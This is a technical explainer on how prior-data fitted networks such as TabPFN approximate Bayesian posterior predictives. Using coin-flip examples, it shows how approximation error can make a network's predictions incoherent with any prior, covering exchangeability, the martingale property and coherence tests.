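# When a neural network's predictions fit no prior: approximation error in amortized Bayesian inference

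## How a trained network stands in for Bayesian prediction

Bayesian prediction forecasts the next observation from the earlier ones. The forecaster first assigns a probability to each possible source of the data, revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive, and then averages the forecasts of all the sources, weighted by the revised probabilities. For most practical problems, this calculation is too slow to carry out exactly. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) proposed training a neural network to output an approximation of the result directly, and named such a network a prior-data fitted network, or PFN. The best-known PFN, TabPFN, takes a table with known outcomes plus a new row without one, and outputs a probability for each possible value of the missing outcome. It needs no training on that table.

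### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias θ, its long-run share of heads. A prior is a probability distribution over the possible data sources before any data arrive. Here each value of θ is one possible source, and the uniform prior gives equal density to all values between 0 and 1. The probability of heads on the first flip is the average of θ under that prior, which is 1/2.

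Suppose the first flip lands heads. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each θ by the probability that this θ gave to the result, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The flat density turns into the density 2θ, which is lowest for coins that hardly ever land heads and highest for coins that nearly always do. This revised distribution is the posterior. Averaging θ under it gives the probability of heads on the second flip:

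∫ θ · 2θ dθ = 2/3, with θ running from 0 to 1.

If the first flip had landed tails, the same steps would give 1/3. In general, after n flips with h heads, the probability that the next flip lands heads is (1 + h)/(2 + n), a formula that goes back to Laplace in the eighteenth century. For example, seven heads in ten flips give 8/12.

These numbers are values of the posterior predictive, the probability of the next observation after Bayes' rule has combined a prior with the data so far. They result from using a uniform prior. A forecaster who starts out strongly convinced that the coin is nearly fair would also be following Bayes' rule, but would move only slightly from 1/2 after one head.

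### From predictions back to a prior

Multiplying the predictions along a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence. For the coin above, heads then tails has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and tails then heads has the same probability. The flips of this coin are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence does not depend on the order of its items.

The coin flips are not independent. If they were, the first flip would not change the forecast for the second, and the forecaster would learn nothing. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that the dependence describes the forecaster's information. Each flip gives information about θ, and therefore about the other flips, without physically affecting them.

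The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence has the structure of the coin example. It is a mixture of sequences whose items are independent and identically distributed, and the mixing weights are the prior. In symbols, for any number n of observations,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁ | θ) × … × p(xₙ | θ) dπ(θ).

Here p(x | θ) is the probability of a single outcome x under source θ, and π is the prior. For the coin with a uniform prior, the integral of θ(1 − θ) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, which matches the step-by-step predictions for heads then tails. In the general version of the theorem, θ stands for an entire probability distribution over outcomes, so the result applies beyond coins.

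Textbooks usually derive predictions from a prior, whereas de Finetti's theorem derives a prior from predictions. A forecaster may assign probabilities to every possible sequence of observations without ever thinking about priors. If those probabilities don't depend on the order of the observations, and the sequence could continue without end, exactly one prior π fits them. If they do depend on order, the theorem supplies no π. For an urn that holds white and black balls in unknown proportion, Fortini and Petrone warn against taking the formula to mean that someone first drew the urn's composition at random from π and then began to draw balls. The composition is fixed, and π describes what the forecaster knows about it.

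Most practical problems have inputs as well as outcomes. A table of houses might list size and location (the input x) and price (the outcome y). The order of the rows usually carries no information, so the rows play the part of the flips. A data source is now a whole relationship between inputs and outcomes, and the posterior predictive for a new input x, given a dataset D, is

π(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) dπ(θ | D),

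where π(θ | D) is the posterior, provided that the new input by itself carries no news about θ.

### Training on simulated data

For the coin, this integral has a one-line exact solution, but for richer priors an exact solution rarely exists, so statisticians approximate the integral. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a long series of samples from the posterior. Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest distribution in a simpler family. Both methods have to be rerun for every new dataset.

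Amortized inference means training a network once so that it maps any dataset directly to an approximate Bayesian answer. The term comes from accounting, where a large one-time cost is spread over all later uses. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes PFNs as moving the computation needed for learning from the moment of use to a single training phase. Other amortized methods existed before PFNs. *SelectPFN* (2026) contrasts PFNs, which predict the next observation directly, with networks that learn the posterior over the parameters of one fixed simulator.

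The training procedure is short. For the coin it would run as follows.

1. Draw a data source from the prior: pick θ uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a dataset from that source, say eleven flips.
3. Hide one of the values and give the network the rest.
4. Score the network's prediction of the hidden value by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what happened (lower is better), and adjust the network's weights a little in the direction that lowers the score.

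The procedure then repeats a very large number of times, with a new θ each time and datasets of varying length. The network does not receive θ as an input. The procedure requires only a program that can sample from the prior, not a formula for it. Older methods require more than this, so the procedure can use priors that they can't handle.

*Position* (Müller, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN's prior as a program that builds random structural causal models, which are graphs where each variable depends on others through simple functions plus noise. The program uses the values at some nodes as the columns of a table and those at another node as the outcome. The network trains only on this artificial data and receives real data only when somebody uses it. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) reports that the first TabPFN trained on simulated tables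 of 1 to 1,023 rows. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) lists 12 layers for version 2 and 18 or 24 for TabPFN-2.5 and TabPFN-3.

The original PFN is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, but Müller and colleagues removed the component that marks each item's position, so shuffling the rows of the dataset doesn't change the prediction. When the outcome is a continuous number, the network divides the range into bins and outputs a probability for each, so its output is always a full distribution. In an early test, they trained a PFN on a Gaussian process, a standard prior over smooth curves for which exact predictions can be computed. The PFN's averages and intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. On a version of that prior with no exact solution, the PFN was 1,000 to 8,000 times faster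 than a leading Monte Carlo method and scored better.

### Why the exact answer minimizes the loss

At no point does the procedure apply Bayes' rule. That it nevertheless pushes the network towards the posterior predictive follows in two steps.

First, sort all the rounds of training by what the network received. Take the rounds where it received a single head and had to predict one hidden flip. Its input is identical in all of them, so its output must be identical too. The hidden flips differ from round to round. Coins with a high θ are over-represented in this group, because they produce heads more often, and they are over-represented in exact proportion to θ, which is the reweighting that Bayes' rule prescribes. So two thirds of the hidden flips in the group are heads. The same holds for every other input: among all the rounds that share a dataset D, the hidden values follow the posterior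 predictive π(· | D). If the network's output for that dataset is q(· | D), its average log loss over the group is

−Σ π(y | D) log q(y | D), summed over the possible outcomes y.

Second, split this sum into two parts:

−Σ π(y | D) log π(y | D) + Σ π(y | D) log [π(y | D) / q(y | D)].

The first part does not depend on the network, so training cannot change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π to q, which measures the average extra log loss from predicting with q when outcomes follow π. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the loss for this group is lowest only when q equals π. The same reasoning applies to every group, so only the exact posterior predictive minimizes the total loss.

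For example, after one head the exact prediction is 2/3. A network that outputs 0.6 instead has an average log loss of 0.646 (using natural logarithms), against 0.637 for the exact answer, and the difference of about 0.009 is the KL divergence. An error of nearly seven percentage points in the probability therefore adds very little to the loss that training reduces.

Müller and colleagues gave this derivation in their 2021 paper. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) restate it and prove that the minimizer is unique, but only on datasets that the prior can generate. On any other dataset, the training loss does not constrain the output. The result also concerns the best of all possible functions, whereas a real network can represent only some functions and is trained for a finite number of rounds. Nagler assumes that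 normally no setting of the weights reproduces the posterior predictive exactly. Hülskamp and colleagues measure the remaining gap by the average KL divergence between the exact posterior predictive and the network's output, which they call the amortization error. They find it small, but not zero, for the networks they could check.

### Language models as a looser case

A PFN adapts to a new dataset without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, best known from large language models, which can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Language models also learn by predicting hidden items (the next fragment of text) under log loss. In *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, Ye and Namkoong (2024) use de Finetti's theorem to show that if a sequence model gives a set of documents the same probability in every order, its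 next-step probabilities are posterior predictives under some prior. They also point out that transformers that track the position of each item, including language models, lack this symmetry by default.

Whoever trains a PFN chooses the prior and can sample from it at any time, but language models learn first from text that people wrote, and no one specified a prior over the sources of that text. If such a prior exists, researchers have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

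In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked several open language models about a coin flip in 50 different wordings. Every model favoured heads before any flips had appeared in the prompt. When the prompt then listed flips, the predictions moved from that initial bias roughly as Bayes' rule would move them, though the best fit gave older flips somewhat less weight, which makes the predictions depend on the order of the flips. Gupta, Corona and colleagues do not claim that the models are explicitly Bayesian, only that their predictions behave that way in a simple case.

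Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results in *BayesBench*. They showed seven open models up to 100 coin flips and compared each prediction with (1 + h)/(2 + n), the formula for the uniform prior. The predictions moved in the right direction, but those of the smaller models stayed too close to 1/2, and those of the larger models often went too far towards 0 or 1. These errors are hard to interpret, because a model that updated correctly from a different prior would also deviate from the formula. A PFN's predictions can be compared with a definite target, because the prior used to train it is known.

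### Near the minimizer

If a PFN reached the minimizer exactly, its predictions would follow from the prior built into the simulator, which for the coin makes all biases equally likely. Müller, Reuter and colleagues describe trained PFNs in roughly this way, as Bayesian models that capture the prior behind their training data. Nagler objects that a PFN is not a valid posterior predictive. He sees no reason to think it behaves like one, under any implicit prior, for datasets of a size absent from its training. He prefers to treat it as an ordinary prediction method with many settings, tuned in advance on simulated tasks.

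If a trained network only comes near the minimizer, a single output cannot show whose beliefs it expresses. In the coin example, suppose again that the network returns 0.6 after one head. That could be the uniform prior's answer of 2/3 with an error of 0.067. It is also the exact answer under a prior with density 6θ(1 − θ), which leans mildly towards fair coins. A forecaster unable to choose between the two priors might keep both and report that the probability lies somewhere from 0.6 to 2/3. The two priors would then form a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions used together to represent uncertainty too vague for a single one. The output 0.6 is compatible with all three readings, although the people who trained the network intended only the uniform prior.

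## What it means for predictions to fit no prior

Many priors can fit a network's output after one head. But the network also gives outputs for two heads, for a head and a tail, and for every other dataset, and there may be no prior that fits them all. Even such a network has a Bayesian interpretation in one sense.

### Every prediction rule has a joint distribution

A prediction rule assigns a distribution for the next observation to every possible history. Suppose a network puts the probability of heads at 0.50 before any flips, at 0.70 after a head and at 0.36 after a tail. The last two values are close to the 2/3 and 1/3 that a uniform prior gives. Multiplying the predicted probabilities of the first and second flips gives the probability of each of the four possible sequences.

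| First two flips | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.50 × 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Heads, tails | 0.50 × 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Tails, heads | 0.50 × 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Tails, tails | 0.50 × 0.64 | 0.32 |

The four probabilities add up to 1, so they form a joint distribution over pairs of flips. This would be true for any outputs, because the probabilities of heads and tails add up to 1 at every step. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem extends the construction to infinite sequences. Fortini and Petrone explain that any next-step distributions determine exactly one joint distribution, and that conditioning this joint distribution on a history gives back the original next-step distribution.

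We can even write down a prior by treating each data source as a machine that produces one fixed, endless sequence of heads and tails, and spreading the prior weight over these machines according to the joint distribution. Each new flip eliminates the machines that would have produced the other result, and the remaining weight gives the next forecast. This is Bayes' rule, but it would fit a network with random weights equally well, and the prior contains no assumption about how the future resembles the past.

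*Implicitly Bayesian Prediction Rules in Deep Learning* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2024) calls a prediction rule implicitly Bayesian if it makes the same predictions as some Bayesian model without having an explicit prior. Every rule would qualify if every joint distribution counted as a Bayesian model, so the term distinguishes between rules only if we restrict which models count. The natural restriction for a PFN is the one built into its simulator, where each source produces independent observations from one unchanging distribution, as a coin with a fixed bias does. A rule's predictions can fail to match those of any prior over such sources.

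Predictions can also fail in a second way, because a network has more outputs than the chain rule uses. In the table, the probability that the second flip lands heads is 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.53. The network can also predict that flip directly, without being given a result for the first. If it doesn't receive the positions of the flips, its only output for a flip with no history is 0.50, so it gives two different probabilities for the same event.

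Both failures are called incoherence, which means that the predictions cannot all come from one joint distribution of the required kind. In the first case the joint distribution must be a mixture of fixed sources, while in the second it only has to agree with all the outputs being compared.

### The conditions for a prior over fixed sources

By de Finetti's theorem, a prior over fixed sources exists if the endless sequence is exchangeable. Checking this directly would mean comparing every sequence with all its reorderings. Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini reduced the task to two conditions on the prediction rule, which Fortini and Petrone restate in their review. An endless sequence is exchangeable if and only if both of these hold after every history:

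- **Symmetry in the past.** The forecast for the next observation stays the same if the earlier observations change places.
- **Symmetry of the next two.** The next two observations have the same joint probability in either order.

For a coin with history D, symmetry of the next two means that

P(heads | D) × P(tails | D, heads) = P(tails | D) × P(heads | D, tails).

These conditions are enough because any reordering is a series of swaps between neighbours. For example, swapping the fourth and fifth flips of a long sequence does not affect the forecasts for the first three. The product of the forecasts for the fourth and fifth stays the same by symmetry of the next two. All later forecasts depend on the same flips in a different order, so they stay the same by symmetry in the past. The product of all the forecasts is therefore unchanged, and the same argument applies to any other swap of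 neighbours.

The table shows no violation of the condition on the past, because a history of one flip has only one order. The network fails the other condition, because it assigns probability 0.15 to heads then tails and 0.18 to tails then heads. No prior over coins of fixed bias gives these forecasts. With such a prior, if the probability of heads starts at 0.50 and rises to 0.70 after a head, it must fall to 0.30 after a tail, but the network's falls to 0.36.

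A PFN without position markers makes the same prediction whatever the order of the past observations. For the next two observations to have the same joint probability in either order, its outputs for different datasets must also be related in a particular way. The outputs 0.70 and 0.36 come from separate inputs, and the architecture does not enforce any relation between them.

An order-blind network's forecast depends only on the number of flips and the number of heads so far, so its forecasts for the first 100 flips amount to 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 numbers. An exchangeable rule must also give heads-then-tails the same probability as tails-then-heads for the next two flips. This imposes one equation for each combination of flips and heads up to 98 flips, or 4,950 equations in all, which leaves only 100 free numbers. Order-blindness greatly reduces the number of different forecasts, but it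 doesn't guarantee that any of these equations hold.

In *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier work, including the original PFN paper, for treating order-blind architectures as exchangeable. They call the property these architectures have conditional permutation invariance and prove that it does not guarantee exchangeability. In their synthetic tests, the order-blind designs predicted worse than an ordinary left-to-right transformer, even though they had half of exchangeability built in.

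*Flow Matching Neural Processes* (2025) acknowledges the same gap in neural processes, a related family of networks that map datasets to predictions. Its transformer treats the data as a set, so the order of the points does not affect the predictions. The architecture does not ensure that predictions for different sets of points agree. Training encourages agreement, because the points in each training example all come from one function, but does not guarantee it.

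### The martingale property

A prediction rule has the martingale property if its current prediction always equals the average of its possible predictions after more data, weighted by the rule's own probabilities. The forecaster in the table lacks this property. Before the first flip, its forecast is 0.50, but its forecast for the second flip will be either 0.70 or 0.36, each with probability 0.50, for an average of 0.53.

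Fortini and Petrone give an equivalent form of the property, which is that all future observations have the same distribution given the past. Statisticians call such sequences conditionally identically distributed. Every exchangeable sequence is of this kind. If the order of coin flips carries no information, the forecaster must give the next flip and the one after it the same probability of heads.

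For a coin, the martingale property is equivalent to symmetry of the next two flips. Let p be the current forecast probability of heads, a the forecast after a head and b the forecast after a tail. The martingale property requires p = pa + (1 − p)b. Subtracting pa from both sides gives p(1 − a) = (1 − p)b, which means that heads then tails is as likely as tails then heads. A coin rule with the martingale property can therefore fail to be exchangeable only if its forecasts depend on the order of past flips, at least on histories to which it gives positive probability.

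Here is a rule that does so. It starts at 0.5, and after each flip it moves the forecast one fifth of the way towards the last outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. From a forecast of p it moves up by (1 − p)/5 with probability p and down by p/5 with probability 1 − p. These moves cancel on average, so the martingale property holds after every history. But the order matters:

- Head, tail, head has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.096.
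- Tail, head, head has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.104.

After a head and a tail, the forecast is 0.48 if the tail came last and 0.52 if the head did. The uniform prior's formula, (1 + h)/(2 + n), also moves the forecast towards the last outcome, but by one third of the way after the first flip, one quarter after the second, one fifth after the third, and so on. Because these steps shrink, every flip ends up with the same weight, whereas a constant step gives the newest flip the most weight.

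Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*, construct an example with the opposite bias, in which the oldest flip counts most. Their forecast moves up for heads and down for tails, by 1/8 after the first flip, 1/16 after the second and half as much each time after that. They show that when this forecast is used to generate the flips, the result has the martingale property but is not exchangeable. The forecast is 0.5625 after a head followed by a tail, but 0.4375 after a tail followed by a head.

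Rules of this sort do have a prior in the long run. Fortini and Petrone report that under the martingale property the forecasts converge, and that observations far along the sequence behave more and more like draws from a mixture of fixed sources. Under the one-fifth rule, the forecast can settle only at 0 or 1, because anywhere else a step towards the last outcome still moves it. If the flips follow the rule's own forecasts, they eventually become all heads or all tails, with equal probability. The limiting prior therefore puts half its weight on a two-headed coin and half on a two-tailed one. But a forecast that started from that prior would go to 1 after a single head, whereas the rule's forecast goes to 0.6. The early forecasts still match no prior over fixed coins, though some statisticians accept this and base inference on the martingale property alone.

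With more than two possible outcomes, the martingale property is weaker than symmetry of the next two outcomes. Suppose a spinner can land on red, green or blue, and a rule gives each colour probability 1/3 on the first spin. After red, the rule gives green probability 1. After green it does the same for blue, and after blue it does the same for red. It then keeps predicting that second colour for ever. The average forecast for the second spin is still 1/3 for each colour, and later forecasts do not change, so the martingale property holds. A history of red and green leads to a forecast of green whichever came first, and the other pairs work the same way. But the next two outcomes are not symmetric, because red then green has probability 1/3 and green then red has probability 0.

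*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) lists two necessary conditions for a language model's forecasts to be exchangeable: the order of the examples in the prompt must not affect the forecast, and a direct forecast must equal the average of the forecasts made after imagined data. Failing either condition proves that no prior over fixed sources fits the forecasts. Passing both does not prove that one fits, because the spinner rule also satisfies both.

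Using the rule's own probabilities as weights also means that agreement with a prior places no constraint on forecasts after histories the rule treats as impossible, and real data may contain such histories. Consider forecasting heads by the share of heads so far, h/n, starting from 0.5. This rule ignores order and has the martingale property, so its joint distribution is exchangeable. The matching prior is again half two-headed coin and half two-tailed coin, because after one head the rule gives heads probability 1. If a tail then appears, the prior no longer defines a forecast, since it gave this history probability zero, but the rule still outputs 1/2. In *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), Polson and Zantedeschi use this rule to distinguish consistency with one's own forecasts from Bayesian prediction under a single prior. They show that for every true bias strictly between 0 and 1, the rule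 has a worse expected log loss than (h + 1/2)/(n + 1), because a single wrong forecast made with certainty gives an infinite loss.

### A pair that no endless sequence can contain

Suppose the forecast probability of heads is 0.50 for the first flip, then 0.40 after a head and 0.60 after a tail. The sequences heads-tails and tails-heads each have probability 0.30, so the pair of flips is exchangeable. The average second forecast is 0.50, as the martingale property requires. Yet no prior over coins gives these forecasts.

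No prior can produce these predictions, because they make the probability of two heads 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. A coin with bias θ lands heads twice with probability θ². Under a prior, the probability of two heads is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. Polson and Zantedeschi use the same identity, written for tails, to show that the next forecast alone does not determine the probability of a run. Here the average bias is 0.50, so its square is 0.25. A probability of 0.20 would require a variance of −0.05, but a variance cannot be negative.

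The same reasoning gives a simple test. Under any prior over fixed coins, seeing a head never lowers the forecast probability of another head. The forecast after a head is the average of θ² divided by the average of θ, which is never less than the forecast before it. In a table, the test applies to rows with identical inputs. If a network lowers its probability of "yes" after receiving another row with the same inputs and the outcome "yes", its predictions fit no prior over fixed relationships between inputs and outcomes.

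These forecasts would be reasonable for draws without replacement from an urn with three white and three black balls. The probability of white is 3/6 on the first draw, then 2/5 after a white ball or 3/5 after a black one. The six draws are exchangeable, but de Finetti's theorem does not apply because it needs an infinite sequence and the urn is empty after six draws. As *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019) notes, observations in an infinite exchangeable sequence cannot be negatively correlated, but those in a finite one can be if it is not part of a longer exchangeable sequence.

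The forecasts alone imply the limit of six draws. The covariance between two flips is 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, and each flip has variance 0.25. In an exchangeable sequence of n flips, the variance of the number of heads is therefore 0.25n − 0.05n(n − 1), which is negative when n is above 6. Variance cannot be negative, so a network with these three outputs must violate one of the exchangeability conditions by the seventh flip, although the first two flips show no violation.

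A PFN handles only finite datasets, so this exception applies to it, but the effect is small when the datasets are large. If a sequence of 1,000 flips is exchangeable and each flip has a 0.50 chance of heads, the covariance between any two flips cannot fall below −0.25/999, so the probability that both are heads must be at least about 0.2497. For practical purposes, the floor is still 0.25 for a network meant for datasets of that size.

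### Coherence for one history, one target and one update

Exchangeability concerns all histories at once and assumes that order carries no information. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, define a condition that makes neither demand. It starts from a history, which is the data seen so far, a target Y, which is the quantity to predict, and an update Z, which is one or more further observations that will arrive before anyone asks about Y again. The network supplies three parts:

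1. the current forecast for the target, P(Y);
2. the current forecast for the update, P(Z);
3. the forecast for the target after each possible result z of the update, P(Y after z).

The expected future forecast is the average of the third part, weighted by the second. The predictions are coherent if it equals the current forecast:

P(Y = y) = Σ P(Z = z) × P(Y = y after z), summed over the possible results z, for every value y.

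If this equation fails, no joint distribution for Y and Z has all three parts. By the chain rule, the forecast for the update and the forecasts after it determine a joint distribution. Summing its probabilities over all results of the update gives the expected future forecast, which is the only distribution for the target consistent with that joint distribution.

The coin from the table is an example. If one flip is the target and the other is the update, the three parts are 0.50 for the target, 0.50 for the update, and 0.70 or 0.36 for the target after the update. The expected future forecast is therefore 0.53. Somebody who priced bets at both 0.50 and 0.53 would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

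The target and the update can be of different kinds. Suppose a lender's network gives applicant A a 0.40 probability of default and applicant B 0.10. Adding B's row to the data changes A's probability to 0.58 if B defaulted and 0.39 if B repaid. The expected future forecast for A is 0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90 × 0.39 = 0.409, but the current forecast is 0.40. Changing 0.39 to 0.38 would restore coherence for this target and update.

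Reason and colleagues stress that the condition is local, so it can hold in one case and fail in another. A network may be coherent with 50 rows of data but not with 500, for applicant A but not for applicant C, or when one row arrives but not when ten arrive together. They call a procedure "globally coherent" only if it satisfies the condition for every admissible history, target and update.

Forecasts for A and B can pass the averaging check in both directions and still fit no joint distribution. After the correction above, the current forecast for A equals its expected value once B's result is known. Suppose B's probability of default becomes 0.20 if A defaulted and 1/30 if A repaid. The expected future forecast for B is then 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 1/30 = 0.10, which equals the current one. But the probability that both default is 0.10 × 0.58 = 0.058 if B's result arrives first and 0.40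 × 0.20 = 0.080 if A's does. The symmetry condition for rows of a table compares these two joint probabilities, so it fails here.

Locality limits any guarantee of coherence. Reason and colleagues also see it as an advantage, because it focuses attention on the predictions and updates that people will actually use. If a lender only adds results in monthly batches, incoherence under single-row updates may never affect a decision. Researchers can also apply the condition to a network without knowing its training prior. They have found violations in TabPFN and other approximate methods.

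Coherent predictions can be inaccurate. A rule that assigns heads a probability of 0.50 after every history, even a thousand heads in a row, is coherent because it follows from a prior that puts all its weight on a fair coin.

### When order carries information

Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption for repeated flips of one coin, or for rows of a table collected under unchanged conditions. If the coin wears down with use, or if the rows are monthly sales, recent observations are more useful for predicting the next one than old ones are, so a forecaster who ignored their order would lose information.

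The forecasts in the first example would be reasonable for a coin that drifts towards heads. A forecaster could give the first flip a 0.50 chance of heads and the second a 0.53 chance. This violates the martingale property, which compares forecasts for successive flips, but it is not an error, because the flips have different distributions. The condition of Reason and colleagues still applies with the second flip as a fixed target, so a direct forecast for that flip must also be 0.53. A PFN that does not receive positions cannot distinguish the two flips and has to output 0.50 for both. Drift therefore cannot justify a violation of the martingale property by such a PFN unless time is added as an input.

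For language models, exchangeability also depends on the unit of text being reordered. Ye and Namkoong apply it to whole documents, such as question-and-answer pairs, rather than to the fragments of text within them. Answered questions can usually be reordered without loss, unlike the words within an answer. Even for whole examples, the prompt affects whether order should matter. The lower weight that Gupta, Corona and colleagues found for older flips departs from Bayesian prediction if the prompt specifies a coin of fixed bias. If the prompt leaves open whether the bias changes, a prior that allows the bias to drift could justify the lower weight.

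When order should not matter, a modeler can shuffle the examples several times and average the forecasts, as Jayasekera and colleagues do for language models. They treat agreement with imagined data separately, by restricting their method to additional queries for which the direct and the averaged forecast are close. The one-fifth rule shows why shuffling alone would not be enough. Averaging over both orders gives a forecast of 0.50 after one head and one tail, and leaves the forecast of 0.68 after two heads unchanged. After a single head, the forecast is still 0.60, but the expected next forecast is now 0.60 × 0.68 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.608. Averaging therefore removes the dependence on order but also loses the martingale property that the original rule had.

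## How approximation error breaks the fit

On data that the prior commonly produces, training brings a PFN's predictions close to the exact posterior predictive, which fits a prior by construction. But training doesn't ensure that the remaining errors are compatible with one another, and very small errors are enough to rule out every prior.

### A loss that scores one history at a time

Suppose training on the uniform prior produced the network that gives heads a probability of 0.50 before any flips, 0.70 after a head and 0.36 after a tail. The exact forecasts are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3. The KL divergence from the exact forecast to the network's is zero before the first flip, 0.0026 nats after a head and 0.0016 nats after a tail (a nat is the unit of log loss under natural logarithms). The first flip is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the errors in the second forecast raise its expected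 log loss by about 0.002 nats, from the exact forecast's 0.637.

Changing 0.36 to 0.30 would give forecasts that fit a prior, one that puts slightly more weight on strongly biased coins. It would also raise the average excess loss to 0.0026 nats, because 0.30 is further from 1/3 than 0.36 is. Of these two networks, the one that fits no prior therefore has the lower training loss.

This can happen because each training round scores a single prediction from a single dataset, so the forecasts after a head and after a tail never appear in the same term of the loss. The same weights produce both forecasts, and improving one also shifts the other, but no term of the loss penalizes an imbalance between them. They balance only if both errors vanish or happen to cancel.

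Modelers can add a loss term that compares a network's outputs with each other, and researchers have tried this with networks that output a posterior over parameters. By Bayes' rule, the prior density times the probability of the data, divided by the posterior density, is the same number for every θ. For the coin after one head, it is 1 × θ / 2θ = 1/2. *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2023) proposed a self-consistency loss based on symmetries of the joint model of parameters and data. According to *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025), minimizing this loss alone would in principle recover the exact posterior. In practice, the loss takes extreme values when the initial network is poor, and training often diverges, so modelers still need the usual simulation-based loss as well. A comparable term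 for a PFN would compare forecasts before and after an additional row, but the standard PFN loss doesn't include one.

### Rare histories and different dataset sizes

The loss is an average over training rounds, so an error on one history is weighted by how often the prior produces that history. For example, a prior with density proportional to θ⁴⁹(1 − θ)⁴⁹ puts about 95% of its weight on coins with a bias between 0.4 and 0.6. It produces 20 heads in about one of every 212,000 sequences of 20 flips. The exact forecast after that run is 70/120, or about 0.58. A network that outputs 0.50 instead adds 0.014 nats to the loss whenever the run occurs, but this raises the average loss over 20-flip sequences by less than a ten-millionth of a nat. An error of one percentage point near 0.50, on a history that makes up a tenth of the rounds, adds about 300 times as much to the average. Training therefore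 corrects the error on the common history long before the error on the rare one.

Dataset size matters in a similar way. Nagler points out that the form of the posterior predictive changes as data accumulate. With a single row it is close to the average over all sources and hardly varies with the inputs, while with many rows it can follow a complicated relationship. If the network cannot represent the exact answer at every size, the best weights for 10 rows generally differ from the best weights for 1,000. Training on a mixture of sizes produces a compromise, influenced most by the most frequent sizes. However, every update adds rows, so coherence depends on how the forecasts at different sizes relate to each other.

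### What a limited summary loses

A network can store only a limited amount of what it extracts from a dataset. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *A Statistical Assessment of Amortized Inference Under Signal-to-Noise Variation and Distribution Shift*, describe Deep Sets, a simple design that ignores the order of the observations. It turns each observation into a vector with one small network, adds the vectors, and turns the sum into an output with a second network. For coin flips, the summed vector needs only two numbers, because the number of flips and the number of heads determine the exact forecast. For a prior over complicated relationships, a summary of fixed size generally has to discard some relevant information.

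Shreshtth and colleagues note that adding the vectors, unlike averaging them, preserves the number of observations, which Bayesian inference needs. Suppose a network predicting the coin's next flip receives only the share of heads so far. One head and two heads both give a share of 1, so the network outputs the same probability of heads after both, say 0.8. Under a prior, a second head can leave the forecast unchanged only if the posterior after the first head already puts all its weight on a bias of 0.8. A tail after the first head would then leave the forecast unchanged too. But a head and a tail give a share of one half, so no prior fits unless the network's forecast for that share is also 0.8.

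Transformers keep a separate vector for every row, so they don't compress the whole dataset into one sum. They still combine these vectors by attention, which takes averages with weights that add up to 1. If all rows are identical, this average is the same for one row as for ten, so the network must pass the number of rows to the output in some other way.

The one-fifth coin rule stores even less, keeping only its current forecast. Under the uniform prior, the exact steps shrink as flips accumulate, so a rule that doesn't track the number of flips cannot match them. One fifth is right only for the third flip. After a single head, the forecast of 0.60 is too low. After hundreds of flips of a fair coin, the forecast still fluctuates around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.17, whereas the exact forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.025 after 400 flips. The rule's dependence on order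 adds little log loss. After one head and one tail, in either order, its forecast misses the exact 0.50 by 0.02, which adds only 0.0008 nats.

### Three parts of the amortization error

In *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference*, Melnychuk, Javurek and Feuerriegel (2026) attribute amortization errors to limited expressivity, meaning that the network can represent only some functions. For their theory, they define an idealized prior-data fitted network (PFN) expressive enough to match the exact posterior on every dataset the prior can generate. Limited expressivity explains only part of a real network's error, because training may not find the best function the network can represent. Hülskamp and colleagues split the amortization error into three gaps.

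| Part | Gap in expected log loss between | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | The exact posterior predictive and the best network of the given architecture | A larger or better architecture |
| Estimation error | That best network and the network with the lowest loss on the M datasets | More simulated datasets |
| Optimization error | The network with the lowest loss on the M datasets and the one that training delivers | No guaranteed remedy |

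A network that receives only the share of heads has an approximation error that further training cannot remove. Estimation error arises because the network trains on a finite sample of M datasets from the prior. This error should become negligible, since a simulator can produce as many datasets as computing time allows, and in theory the error falls in proportion to 1/M. Optimization error depends on the path training takes from random starting weights. For networks of this kind, increasing the size or training longer is not guaranteed to reduce it.

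### Measuring the gap against a reference

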